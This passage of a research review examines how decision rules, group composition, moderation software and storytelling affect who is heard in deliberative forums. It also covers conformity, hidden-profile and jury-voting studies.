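| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
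| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke only about 60% as much as the average man in her group, and women reached an equal share only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, a lone woman came much closer to the men. But adding more women did not raise each woman's share, and the gap widened because the remaining men talked more, with a lone man taking 28.9% of the speaking time.

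Karpowitz and colleagues explain this by the expectations that each rule creates. Under majority rule, three members who agree can ignore the other two. Under unanimity, any member can block the decision, so the group has to find out what each member thinks, and people come to expect that everyone should have a say. This protects whichever sex is outnumbered. With this protection, outnumbered women came close to an equal share of the talking, and outnumbered men exceeded it. The experiment shows that the rule affected who talked, but it did not test this explanation separately.

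Neither a member's attitude to equality nor her agreement with the group's initial majority explained why women spoke less. The researchers had also considered these factors to see whether women were quieter because they held different views on redistribution or because someone else had already made their point.

The paper's claim that the gap "disappears" under unanimity when women are few is a little too strong. With two women, the gap was 4.0 percentage points under unanimity and 5.6 under majority rule. Only the second was statistically significant, but each average comes from just six or seven groups. Better evidence supports the broader pattern that adding women narrows the gap under majority rule and widens it under unanimity, because that finding draws on all 64 mixed groups.

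Votes for the most influential member followed a similar pattern. The last column shows how often a woman would have received the most votes if every member had had an equal chance, ignoring ties.

| Groups | A woman came top | Expected from numbers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women outnumbered, majority rule | 13% | 29% |
| Women outnumbered, unanimity | 25% | 28% |
| Men outnumbered, majority rule | 73% | 71% |
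| Men outnumbered, unanimity | 53% | 69% |

Under majority rule, no woman who was the only woman in her group was judged its most influential member. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that speaking time accounted for 59% of the combined effect of the number of women and the decision rule on the influence gap between men and women. That estimate assumes that speaking more makes people more influential, but a group may also give more time to people it already respects.

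### Interruptions and topics

The same recordings show how members reacted to one another. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, counted an interruption when two people spoke at once for at least half a second, the first had been speaking for at least 1.5 seconds, and the second spoke for at least one second. Coders marked it as positive if it supported the speaker or completed her thought, and as negative if it disagreed or changed the subject. Two coders agreed on 83% of judgments about positive interruptions and 79% about negative ones, which is only moderately reliable after correcting for chance agreement.

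In groups that decided by majority rule, about 70% of men's positive or negative interruptions of women were negative when there were few women, compared with less than 20% when there were many. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model. The number of women made no difference in groups that had to decide unanimously. The way members interrupted men did not change with the number of women or the decision rule.

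The outnumbered women mainly lacked support. Under majority rule, they received positive interruptions at 40% of the rate of men in their group, while negative interruptions did not become clearly more common. In one such group, a man told a woman "go ahead, I talk too much" and then interrupted her repeatedly over the next half-minute.

Women who received a more negative mix of interruptions also got fewer votes for influence, even after the researchers allowed for how often they spoke. The link was weaker for men. It may not be causal, because an unpersuasive argument could both attract objections and lose votes.

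The team also found that in groups with many women and majority rule, women spoke more about children, families and the poor, men shifted toward the same topics, and the groups tended to support more generous redistribution. Unequal speaking can therefore change which considerations a group weighs, as well as who feels included.

### Class, education and race

Results from five American deliberative polls are more encouraging. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) analysed 1,474 participants in 99 small groups, who discussed foreign policy, elections, health care and education. Four of the polls were online by voice only, and one was face to face. Siu works at the Stanford centre that runs deliberative polls, so she has an interest in the results, but she reports several measures that could have revealed domination.

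Men and women did not differ significantly in minutes spoken, words or number of statements. People with higher incomes spoke for more time and used more words, but spoke less often. Differences by race and age were inconsistent. The largest difference was in the poll on health care and education, where non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13.

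Siu then checked whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their more privileged members. They moved towards the average opinion of men 51.5% of the time, of graduates 54.2%, of people with higher incomes 52.6% and of white people 48.4%. These averages are close to the 50% expected by chance, although in one poll the figure for graduates was 71.4%. The measure ignores how far groups moved, so a tiny move away from the graduates' view counts as much as a large move towards it. People who talked more did not pull the others towards their views.

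Siu also found that groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, contrary to what critics of deliberation would predict. But this finding compares whole groups, so it does not show that less educated individuals gave more reasons than the graduates in the same group.

In the Europolis poll on migration, by contrast, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) graded individual participants on the Discourse Quality Index and found that working-class members were less likely to deliberate to a high standard. They also found that participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion contained reasoned justification. People who justify their demands less fully may therefore have less influence even when they speak for the same amount of time. However, part of the class gap may come from the grading, because arguments from personal experience score low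 on the index.

According to FORRT's record of *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, other researchers reran the study's original code on its original data in 2022. They obtained the same coefficient for one main claim (0.130 from 174 people, p = 0.049). The result only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05, and nobody collected new data to test it.

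India's constitution requires village assemblies, public meetings where residents question officials about roads, water and benefits. Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) analysed transcripts from Tamil Nadu and found that women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer from officials. A quota requires some villages to elect a woman as president. Having a female president did little to make women speak more, but it made officials more likely to answer them, an effect that a study of speaking time alone would have missed.

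### Why the findings differ

Moderation probably explains part of the contrast between Siu's polls and the experiment on redistribution. Siu's online participants joined a queue to speak, and a moderator could pause a speaker or move people up the queue. The experimental groups had to manage their own conversation.

The tasks also differed. The experimental groups had to agree on a rule for sharing real money, and under majority rule some members could win at the expense of others. Participants in a deliberative poll make no joint decision, so they have less reason to compete for speaking time. Residents at an Indian village assembly have more at stake than either group, because they are asking people with power over them for something they need.

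A finding of no significant difference between men and women does not rule out small differences, and people who speak for equal amounts of time may still get unequal responses. Siu did not measure interruptions or whether others took up a speaker's points. The experiment on gender did not compare classes or races, because the researchers recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants. The studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, although Siu's results show that men need not dominate mixed groups.

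### Heard less whatever they say

In her 1997 essay *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people whom others already regard as worth listening to. She wrote, in a passage that Karpowitz and colleagues quote, that if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others, "one democratic standard has fallen". She also argued that prejudice may lead a group to ignore some people however good their reasons are. In that case, teaching those people to argue better would not help them, and the listeners might not realise they were ignoring anyone.

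Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that participants cannot easily "unsee" one another's bodies or stop imagining one another's backgrounds, and that what they see affects how they interpret what they hear.

None of these studies tested Sanders's claim directly by having different people say the same words to similar groups. The experiment on redistribution came closest. Random assignment made the women in each condition similar on average, yet men interrupted them differently from one condition to another. This suggests that how a woman is received depends partly on the group she is in. But the setting may also have changed what the women said or how confidently they said it, so the experiment cannot show that the same remark would have been received differently.

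The Indian transcripts fit Sanders's claim better than speaking times do, because they suggest that officials could neglect even women who spoke. But women may have raised different problems from men, which were harder for officials to answer.

Siu's polls are evidence against the broad version of the claim, that privileged members routinely pull groups towards their views. Four of the polls hid people's faces, which may have helped, although voices and accents still reveal a good deal. The evidence as a whole supports Sanders's warning that polite, formally equal discussion can leave some people unheard. It doesn't suggest that this is inevitable, because changing the voting rule or the number of women altered how men treated women in the same kind of discussion.

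### What organisers can change

Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they are a large majority. Organisers can easily choose a rule, though unanimity may also pressure dissenters. Changing the composition of groups is harder because the forum has a fixed number of women. Suppose an assembly has 50 women and 50 men at 20 tables of five. If organisers seated four women and one man at each of 12 tables, the other eight tables would have 38 men and two women between them. Most women would be in a favourable group, but most men would hardly hear from a woman until the plenary session.

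Women in the experiment talked for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority. All-female groups might suit an early session in which women work out what they want to raise, but keeping men and women apart throughout a forum would defeat much of the purpose of bringing them together.

Human facilitators can invite quiet members to speak and stop long speeches. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators often focus more on airing a range of views than on equal speaking time. Siu's results suggest that an active moderator with a speaking queue can keep participation fairly even, but her polls had no unmoderated groups for comparison. Limits on turns, like the one-minute rule in Spada and Vreeland's classroom experiment, may also help members who hold a minority view.

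Software can apply such rules without a moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) helped build the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which they describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. Groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that everyone can see, and after 45 seconds the turn passes to the next person.

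The queue makes it hard to hold the floor by talking over people, but it does not guarantee equal time. If nobody else asks to speak, one person can take several turns in a row. The developers also tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but they found people preferred the ordinary one because they could see how it worked. A strict queue would also block supportive interjections along with hostile ones, and outnumbered women in the experiment lacked mainly support. The platform, however, allows brief interruptions, which may reduce this problem.

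*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes automated turn-taking as a way to give people fair opportunities to speak regardless of their assertiveness or status. But shy people still have to join the queue, so the Stanford platform privately prompts anyone who has been silent for three minutes, for example by asking what someone who disagrees with them would say.

Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, tested these prompts by having the software randomly skip some. Participants requested a turn to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the 27,899 prompts sent and 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped. Prompting therefore increased requests by about 65%, but this was only about one extra request for every 25 prompts. The first prompt to a person had the largest effect, and by the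 fourth there was none.

The prompts did not seem to produce filler. On measures such as justification and novelty, a language model rated the remarks that followed them at least as highly as those that followed skipped prompts. But the researchers had checked the model's ratings against those of eight people on only 30 statements, and the eight agreed only weakly about novelty. When quiet people speak more, participation becomes more equal, but the gap between social groups narrows only if members of disadvantaged groups respond to the prompts at least as often as everyone else.

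An early comparison of two Japanese polls, one in person and one on the platform, gave the developers preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online. The two polls involved different people, so the platform may not have caused the difference. Two later studies assigned people at random. In Finland, participants met with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on the platform without one. Their opinions changed by similar amounts in all three settings. According to Gelauff and colleagues, a 2026 report on a trial in Nepal, where the technology was less reliable, mostly confirmed this result. These trials suggest that software can replace a human moderator without much effect on how opinions change, but similar average changes could hide differences in whose arguments produced them.

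## Stories, testimony and emotion

On the original Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a speaker who backs a demand only with illustrations scores 1 out of 3 for justification, which Steenbergen and colleagues call "inferior justification". Suppose a hospital cleaner tells a citizens' assembly on transport: "You should bring back the nine o'clock bus. Last Tuesday I walked home along the bypass in the rain." She leaves out that her shift ends at half past eight, that a taxi would cost two hours' pay and that the bypass has no pavement. Coders may credit her with these steps only if they are sure that everyone in the debate understood them. Members who drive to work might not understand them, even though members from her estate would.

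Her argument is incomplete, so the low grade is fair to it. But the grade is a poor measure of her contribution, because the drivers learned something from her. The rule about unstated steps favours speakers whose lives the group already understands, even though the group has most to learn from speakers whose lives are unfamiliar to it.

Some researchers have since changed the standard. Jürg Steiner, who helped create the DQI, later co-wrote *Deliberative Transformative Moments* (Jaramillo and Steiner 2014), which counts a personal story as good justification if the speaker links it to the issue. The "justification" score in *Beyond Polarization* measures examples and anecdotes, so the cleaner's same two sentences could score badly on one scale and well on another.

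### What stories might add

As Jaramillo and Steiner point out, Habermas explicitly excludes narratives and images as ways of justifying a claim. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to this kind of restriction in *Communication and the Other* (1996) and wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and narrative as well as argument. Greeting is how people acknowledge one another as worth talking to before they disagree. Speakers use rhetoric to fit what they say to a particular audience and get its attention. Narrative lets people explain an experience to others who have never had it. In her example, wheelchair users at a university ask for resources. Others there may accept that everyone deserves equal access and still have no idea how long it takes to get between two classrooms in a wheelchair.

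In a later book, *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young argues that stories can also reveal a wrong that nobody has yet named. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman could not easily argue that her employer should prohibit it. Women first had to describe what had happened to them at work and find that others recognised it.

Other theorists doubt that reason and feeling can be separated. Sharon Krause, whose work Jaramillo and Steiner review, draws on David Hume to argue that practical reasoning always involves both. On her view, even a speaker who calmly recites a policy's cost relies on listeners to care about the money.

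### Why stories worry theorists

A true story can mislead a group about how common something is. Suppose a medicine helps 990 of every 1,000 patients and harms the other ten. If organisers invite one patient who was helped and one who was harmed to testify, members may think harm is about as common as benefit, although both witnesses told the truth and the panel looked balanced.

Stories are also hard to contest, since few people will ask a grieving father for evidence. Claudia Landwehr, in a comment to Jaramillo and Steiner, warned that listeners can't easily check whether a story is true, and that a speaker may exaggerate or play on their emotions without quite lying. She also suspected that people who argue well tell stories well. If so, allowing stories would help people who are at a disadvantage in argument less than Young hoped. It also wouldn't solve the problem Sanders raised, since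 a group that ignores someone's reasons can ignore that person's experiences too.

Politeness can hide disagreement. In an American discussion forum that David Ryfe studied, a participant agreed with an earlier speaker and then told a story that implied the opposite. This kept the conversation friendly, but it is hard to answer an objection that nobody has stated, and a group may think it agrees when it doesn't.

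### Rebuilding Lower Manhattan

In 2002, New Yorkers used online forums to discuss how to rebuild Lower Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?* (2006), Francesca Polletta and John Lee compared how people used stories and other kinds of claim in these discussions. They found that stories could "secure a sympathetic hearing for positions unlikely to gain such a hearing otherwise" (quoted in Jaramillo and Steiner). They thought this especially important for disadvantaged groups, whose views are more often marginal in policy debates.

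Polletta and Lee attribute the effect partly to stories being open to interpretation. The teller and the listeners can work out together what an experience means, and a listener can accept part of the lesson without conceding the argument. A story about a resident who moved out after the attacks might support cheaper housing, better air monitoring or more financial help, and the group would still have to choose among them.

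People were less willing to use stories when they saw a discussion as technical or directly about policy. If they think personal experience suits a conversation about remembrance but not one about zoning, they will leave it out where it could most affect a decision. An organiser who merely permits stories may not change this, because participants are applying their own standard.

### Former enemies in the same room

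Jaramillo, Maia and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberation Across Deep Divisions. Transformative Moments*, organised discussions between people on opposite sides of violent conflicts.

| Place | Participants | Groups | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2008 | 342 former guerrillas and paramilitaries | 28 | How could people from the political left and right live together in peace? |
| Srebrenica, Bosnia, 2010 | 40 Serbs and Bosniaks | 6 | What would make a better future for the country? |
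| Belém and Belo Horizonte, Brazil, 2014 | 76 police officers and residents of poor neighbourhoods | 6 | How could residents and the police create a culture of peace? |

The moderators asked the question and then did not steer the conversation. The researchers judged whether each contribution kept the discussion at a high or low level or moved it from one to the other. At a high level, people listened respectfully and stayed on the subject, even if a remark was only one word long. Jaramillo and Steiner independently coded one Colombian group and agreed on 98 of 107 contributions.

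One Colombian group had been talking vaguely about social classes when Ernesto, a former paramilitary, described getting lost in a wealthy part of Bogotá with his cousin and a friend. Residents reported them as suspicious, and the police told them to leave. Another former paramilitary then described how people in Cartagena had wanted former fighters out of their neighbourhood. A former guerrilla asked in response how all of them, "poor and rich people, paramilitaries, guerrillas", could help bring peace. The researchers concluded that Ernesto's story had raised the level of discussion by showing both sides that they faced the same discrimination.

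In Srebrenica, a single mother named Sladjana said that no law protected her. Tarik, a Bosniak, replied that the law protected neither men nor women. The researchers coded this as a fall to a low level of deliberation because the speakers expressed despair and offered no way to take the discussion forward. In Brazil, 19-year-old Larissa described how a policeman had stood by while someone nearly robbed her. When two officers suggested explanations, such as that he had been off duty, she grew angrier. The discussion deteriorated when she remarked that he must have been there "for a walk". Her sarcasm caused the decline, since the officers had answered the story itself calmly.

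Across the three countries, stories and rational arguments were about equally successful at raising the level of discussion, but stories lowered it much more often. The researchers found only one argument that lowered it, and it did so because the speaker's arrogance intimidated the others. They recommend supporting an argument with a relevant story.

The comparison is probably biased against stories, because Jaramillo and Steiner seem to have compared good arguments with stories of every quality. They define a personal story broadly enough to include any mention of the speaker's own life, however confused. In the discussion that Ernesto rescued, a former guerrilla had lowered the level by saying that power destroys everything and citing an Austrian author on the social pyramid. The researchers presumably did not count this speech as a rational argument, since they found only one that lowered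 the level, and it did so for a different reason.

The numbers are also small. Jaramillo and Steiner looked closely at six of the Colombian groups and found 30 rises and 30 falls. Personal stories caused only seven of the rises and five of the falls. Without knowing how many stories people told in total, nobody can calculate how likely a story is to cause a fall.

### Belisario's complaint

Another Colombian story shows how much the assessment of a story depends on what researchers regard as productive. Belisario, a former paramilitary, told his group that the police had come to his house to arrest him, destroyed his belongings and mistreated his mother-in-law. The reintegration programme for former fighters gave him a lawyer, whom he met at the same table where the group was now sitting. The lawyer said he could only advise, and gave him directions to a public office: "go straight, and turn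 right, there is a red door". Belisario was too angry to listen, and left. He thought the lawyer should have offered to go with him the following week. He ended by saying that each day one regretted joining the programme more.

His testimony contains several claims, and the group could have answered each of them in a different way.

| Claim | A relevant reply |
|---|---|
| The police acted violently although his papers were in order | Evidence about the raid or the arrest order |
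| The lawyer did too little | An explanation of the lawyer's duties, or an account of better treatment from the same office |
| The lawyer should have accompanied him | Whether the programme has enough staff, or whether a phone call would do |
| He increasingly regrets joining | A question about what would change his mind |
| The programme is failing people like him | Evidence about how others have fared |

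The last claim is only implicit, and one man's experience can't establish it. But he knows more about his own regret than anyone else in the room, although he could exaggerate it.

An organiser might restate the complaint as an argument: "The programme should send someone with former fighters to public offices, because those who get no practical help lose confidence in it." This version links a proposal to a reason, so it would get a 2 for justification on the DQI, and it is easier to vote on. But it leaves out the red door, which shows how someone can receive correct information and still feel abandoned. It also leaves out his admission that he stopped listening, which members could hold against him or take as a sign of how frightened people behave in such meetings. The other members, who used the same offices, would have less to compare with their own experience.

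Jaramillo and Steiner judged that Belisario's story lowered the level of discussion because it was so despairing that talking about peace seemed pointless. The next speakers did say that the war would never end, but one of them, a former guerrilla, also explained that people could lose their jobs by repeatedly taking time off to bring in papers. The group had found a problem that affected both sides, and Belisario had already suggested part of a solution. The moderators, who were there to observe what people did without help, did not ask about it. In an ordinary forum a moderator could have asked, and the same testimony might then have led the group to discuss a solution.

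### How listeners respond

Hearing personal accounts can change people's minds, at least outside formal deliberation. Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* describes a large field experiment on immigration in which a personal narrative produced a lasting shift in attitudes. Attentive, nonjudgmental listening made people less defensive and improved their opinion of the listener, but did not make the message more persuasive. *The Personal is Political* (2025) found that personal accounts of abortion reached a broader audience and persuaded people more than appeals did.

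This may be partly because listeners respect experience. In experiments by Scheve, Zhang and Keil, people rated speakers who explained their views from experience as more rational and more worthy of respect than speakers who cited facts. A strict DQI coder would rank the speakers in nearly the opposite order.

None of this shows that the listeners ended up with better opinions. A moving story about an unusual case could persuade as well as one about a typical case. In a forum, members also hear replies and competing stories, which may offset one another. In *An Effect of Storytelling on Attitude Changes in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Nakazawa, Tatsumi and colleagues (2024) coded participants' opinions, reasons and personal experience at an event modelled on a deliberative poll. Personal experience was significantly related to changes of opinion, but the direction varied across aspects of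 participants' attitudes. The finding does not show whether people learned from the stories or merely reacted to them.

Empathy is one way participants might learn. In *Seeing the Other Side?* (2021), Lala Muradova used Ireland's Citizens' Assembly to study perspective-taking, which means imagining a situation from someone else's position. She argues that members did this more readily when they heard diverse views and both factual arguments and personal stories, and that it helped them form more reflective judgments. A study of one assembly cannot separate the effect of the stories from that of the experts and the months of discussion. Still, her account suggests that empathy can be useful without people giving in to whoever is most upset. Michael Morrell, in work that Jaramillo and Steiner discuss, similarly argues that someone who hears same-sex couples describe their difficulties may still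 oppose same-sex marriage, but will better understand what is at stake.

Empathy is biased towards people who can speak for themselves. A farmer who would lose his land to a reservoir can tell an assembly about his grandfather's orchard, but the assembly cannot hear from the people who would run short of water in 2070 without the reservoir.

### Making room for testimony in the ideal

A defender of the strict ideal could say that stories are needed only because real people are ignorant. Ideal participants would know everything, including about the bypass and the red door. This argument works if testimony supplies only facts that a briefing could have included, but it works less well if understanding a harm partly requires hearing from the person who suffers it, or if, as in Young's example of sexual harassment, nobody yet has the words to describe the harm. In those cases, "complete knowledge"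 has to include an understanding of other people's lives that a philosopher could not reach alone. That supports Habermas's view that people must test norms together, but counts against his exclusion of narrative.

Deliberation can still require that only reasons decide the outcome, but people need not present their reasons as finished arguments. If the cleaner's point is incomplete, the other members share responsibility for asking what she wants them to conclude and how many people are in her position. She in turn has to accept those questions and let someone with a different experience answer her. Otherwise the group would have to accept her story unchallenged, as it would an order from someone nobody may contradict.

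Good information also then depends partly on inclusion. A forum that leaves out people who rely on the evening bus loses their evidence as well as their votes, and another transport expert may not be able to provide that evidence. Balanced information therefore requires first-hand accounts from people a policy would affect in different ways, along with figures on how common each experience is.

Jaramillo and Steiner accept that although stories can put a problem on the agenda, finding a solution also takes rational argument. They cite a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed a language bill over eight sessions. Many members told personal stories at first, but they told fewer as the sessions went on.

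## Pressure to agree and the effect of the decision rule

When a panel has to decide, outnumbered members often give way. If they do so because of a better argument, they are doing what ideal deliberation requires, but people also give way when nobody has offered them any argument. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons for this. *Normative influence* leads people to conform to what others expect of them, for example because they fear ridicule. *Informational influence* leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality.

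A panel member who stops opposing a new tram line because the others are getting impatient is responding to normative influence. The influence is informational if she stops because eleven sensible people have read the same figures and reached the opposite view. That can be a good reason to change her mind, but her agreement adds nothing to what the group knows. If several members reason this way, the size of the majority exaggerates the evidence for its view.

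### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments on people who faced a majority that was plainly wrong. Groups of seven to nine male students had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were secretly working with Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who match the lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time.

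A single opponent had little effect, and subjects erred only 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities, of up to 15, had hardly any more effect than three. Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority helped, cutting the error rate to 9%. If an ally joined the majority after six trials, subjects then made about as many errors as those who had never had an ally, but errors rose less if he left for an appointment with the dean.

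In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had decided the rest of the group was right. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or had thought that disagreeing revealed a defect they had to hide. So both kinds of influence were probably at work. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which suggests that a forum's organisers won't learn much about pressure by asking members whether they felt it.

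Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's experiment to separate the two influences. Each subject faced three other people's wrong answers on 24 judgments.

| Setting | Average number of errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answers given aloud | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, answers given anonymously by pressing a button | 5.92 |
| The same, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Anonymity reduced the errors only modestly, perhaps because many subjects had not realised that nobody could identify their answers. The prize doubled the errors, even though it should have given everyone a reason to be accurate. Seven of the 15 subjects in that setting mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. This is a concern for citizens' assemblies, which try to give members a sense of common purpose. But the students competing for theatre tickets had no chance to discuss anything, and Niemeyer and colleagues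 found that groups reasoned more consistently after group building, which often involved principles for good discussion.

Deutsch and Gerard also had some subjects write their answers on a sheet of paper before they saw anyone else's. These subjects averaged about 1.4 to 2.5 errors, depending on the setting. Organisers could easily copy this by asking members to write down their views before each discussion, though a written commitment may also make people slower to accept a good argument.

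### Later replications

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with students in Bern and had 202 usable cases. Subjects gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct one. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% in 44 close replications, and studies that found 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a textbook chapter, reports that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s. The basic finding is therefore solid, and so is the less famous finding, noted in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, that subjects answered independently on about two thirds of the trials in which the majority was wrong.

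Most questions before a forum, unlike questions about the length of lines, have no right answer. Franzen and Mader therefore asked their subjects five political questions after the others in the room had all said yes or all said no. 72% of subjects said trade unions should have more power when the others had said yes, compared with 29% when the others had said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader regard this as close to the result for lines, but the two figures are not comparable, because the gap combines the effect of hearing "yes" with the effect of hearing "no". Subjects may also have had no firm opinion to abandon, though nobody had given them a reason for either answer. The experiment measured what they said in front of the others, so it can't show whether they believed it.

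### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also go wrong when nobody feels pressure and everyone wants the best answer. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a situation, later called a *hidden profile*, in which the best option looks inferior to each member because each knows only some of the facts in its favour.

Suppose three people must choose between an old mill and a disused station as the site for a health centre. Of eleven equally important facts, seven favour the mill and four favour the station. The numbers are based on an example in Stasser and Titus.

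| Member | Facts she knows for the mill | Facts she knows for the station | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Station |
| Erin | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Station |
| Farah | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Station |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | Mill |

If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. On average, they will mention 2.6 facts for the station and 2.5 for the mill, although the mill has the better case. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which would tilt this discussion further towards the station.

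In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. When each member knew only two of A's good points, though the group together knew all eight, 18% chose A. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might know different things.

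Discussion made matters worse in the groups whose information consistently favoured candidate B. The share of members who privately preferred A fell from 25% to 20%, while the share who preferred B rose from 61% to 75%. Among all the groups with scattered information, seven chose A, and each had at least two members who had preferred A before discussion.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of the unshared information made better decisions. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists two further causes of failure besides the focus on shared information. Members may have too much to remember, and they tend to recall facts that favour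 the option their own information pointed to before the discussion.

Groups need to do more than bring out all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then a record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. As the paper's title suggests, people judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they have already formed. Organisers might therefore do better to ask members what they know before asking which option they prefer.

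Everyone in a citizens' assembly receives the same briefing, but members usually know things from personal experience that the others don't. For example, everyone has read the consultant's estimate of passenger numbers, but perhaps only one member, a hospital cleaner, knows that the road home has no pavement. Members are therefore more likely to bring up the briefing repeatedly, even if nobody is trying to favour it.

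### A juror who votes against her own evidence

The *decision rule*, the share of members who must agree, can also give people a reason to misreport what they think. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) use a mathematical model to argue that a unanimity rule can make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants. Many people expect the rule to protect those defendants, because every juror has to be convinced.

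In the model, each juror receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is correct with probability *p*. The jurors vote at the same time without talking, and the defendant goes free unless all of them vote guilty. Suppose there are 12 jurors, *p* is 0.7, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and every juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 50%.

Suppose a juror has an "innocent" signal. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other 11 jurors all vote guilty, since otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does. So she should decide as if they have all voted guilty. If they vote according to their signals, there would be 11 "guilty" signals against her one "innocent" signal. The odds of guilt would be (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so she should vote guilty.

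But if every juror voted guilty regardless of her signal, the other 11 votes would tell her nothing, and she should vote innocent after all. The stable outcome, called an equilibrium, lies in between. Jurors with a "guilty" signal always vote guilty, and jurors with an "innocent" signal do so with some probability *s*. A juror then votes guilty with probability

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* if the defendant is guilty, and

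*b* = (1 − *p*) + *ps* if the defendant is innocent.

A juror with an "innocent" signal will mix her votes only if guilt and innocence are equally likely when the other 11 vote guilty:

(1 − *p*)*a*¹¹ = *pb*¹¹, so *a*/*b* = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/11) = (7/3)^(1/11) ≈ 1.08.

Substituting for *a* and *b* gives 0.7 + 0.3*s* ≈ 1.08(0.3 + 0.7*s*), so *s* ≈ 0.82. Jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote guilty 82% of the time. The probability that all 12 jurors vote to convict is *b*¹² ≈ 0.877¹² ≈ 0.21 for an innocent defendant and *a*¹² ≈ 0.947¹² ≈ 0.52 for a guilty one.

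| Rule and behaviour | Jury convicts an innocent defendant | Jury acquits a guilty defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their own signals | Less than 0.0001% | 98.6% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| Seven votes of 12, jurors follow their own signals | 3.9% | 11.8% |

If seven votes are enough to convict, jurors no longer have any reason to vote against their signals. A juror's vote then matters only when six of the other 11 vote guilty, and if her own signal is "innocent", the evidence is evenly balanced.

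The 21% figure depends heavily on the 50% threshold. If jurors want to be 90% sure before they convict, the same equations give a 0.5% chance of convicting an innocent defendant and an 86% chance of acquitting a guilty one. With a threshold closer to "beyond reasonable doubt", the main error under unanimity in this example is acquitting the guilty.

### What happens when jurors can talk

One objection is that real jurors talk to one another. If the 12 jurors in the example shared their signals, they would all want to convict whenever at least seven signals pointed to guilt. They would then all vote the same way, so the unanimity rule would have the same 3.9% error rate as the seven-vote rule.

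*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) develops this reply and adds mistrials, because in many courts one vote for acquittal leads to a hung jury and perhaps a new trial, not to an acquittal. An earlier version with the same title (1997) identifies general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely once they can communicate or a mistrial is possible. Unanimity then causes fewer errors than any other rule. Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv later proved more broadly that when jurors deliberate before they vote, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

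Talking helps most when jurors want the same thing. A juror who would convict on much weaker evidence than another has a reason to overstate the evidence of guilt, because the stricter juror must also agree to convict. The other jurors may then discount what she says, even when it is true.

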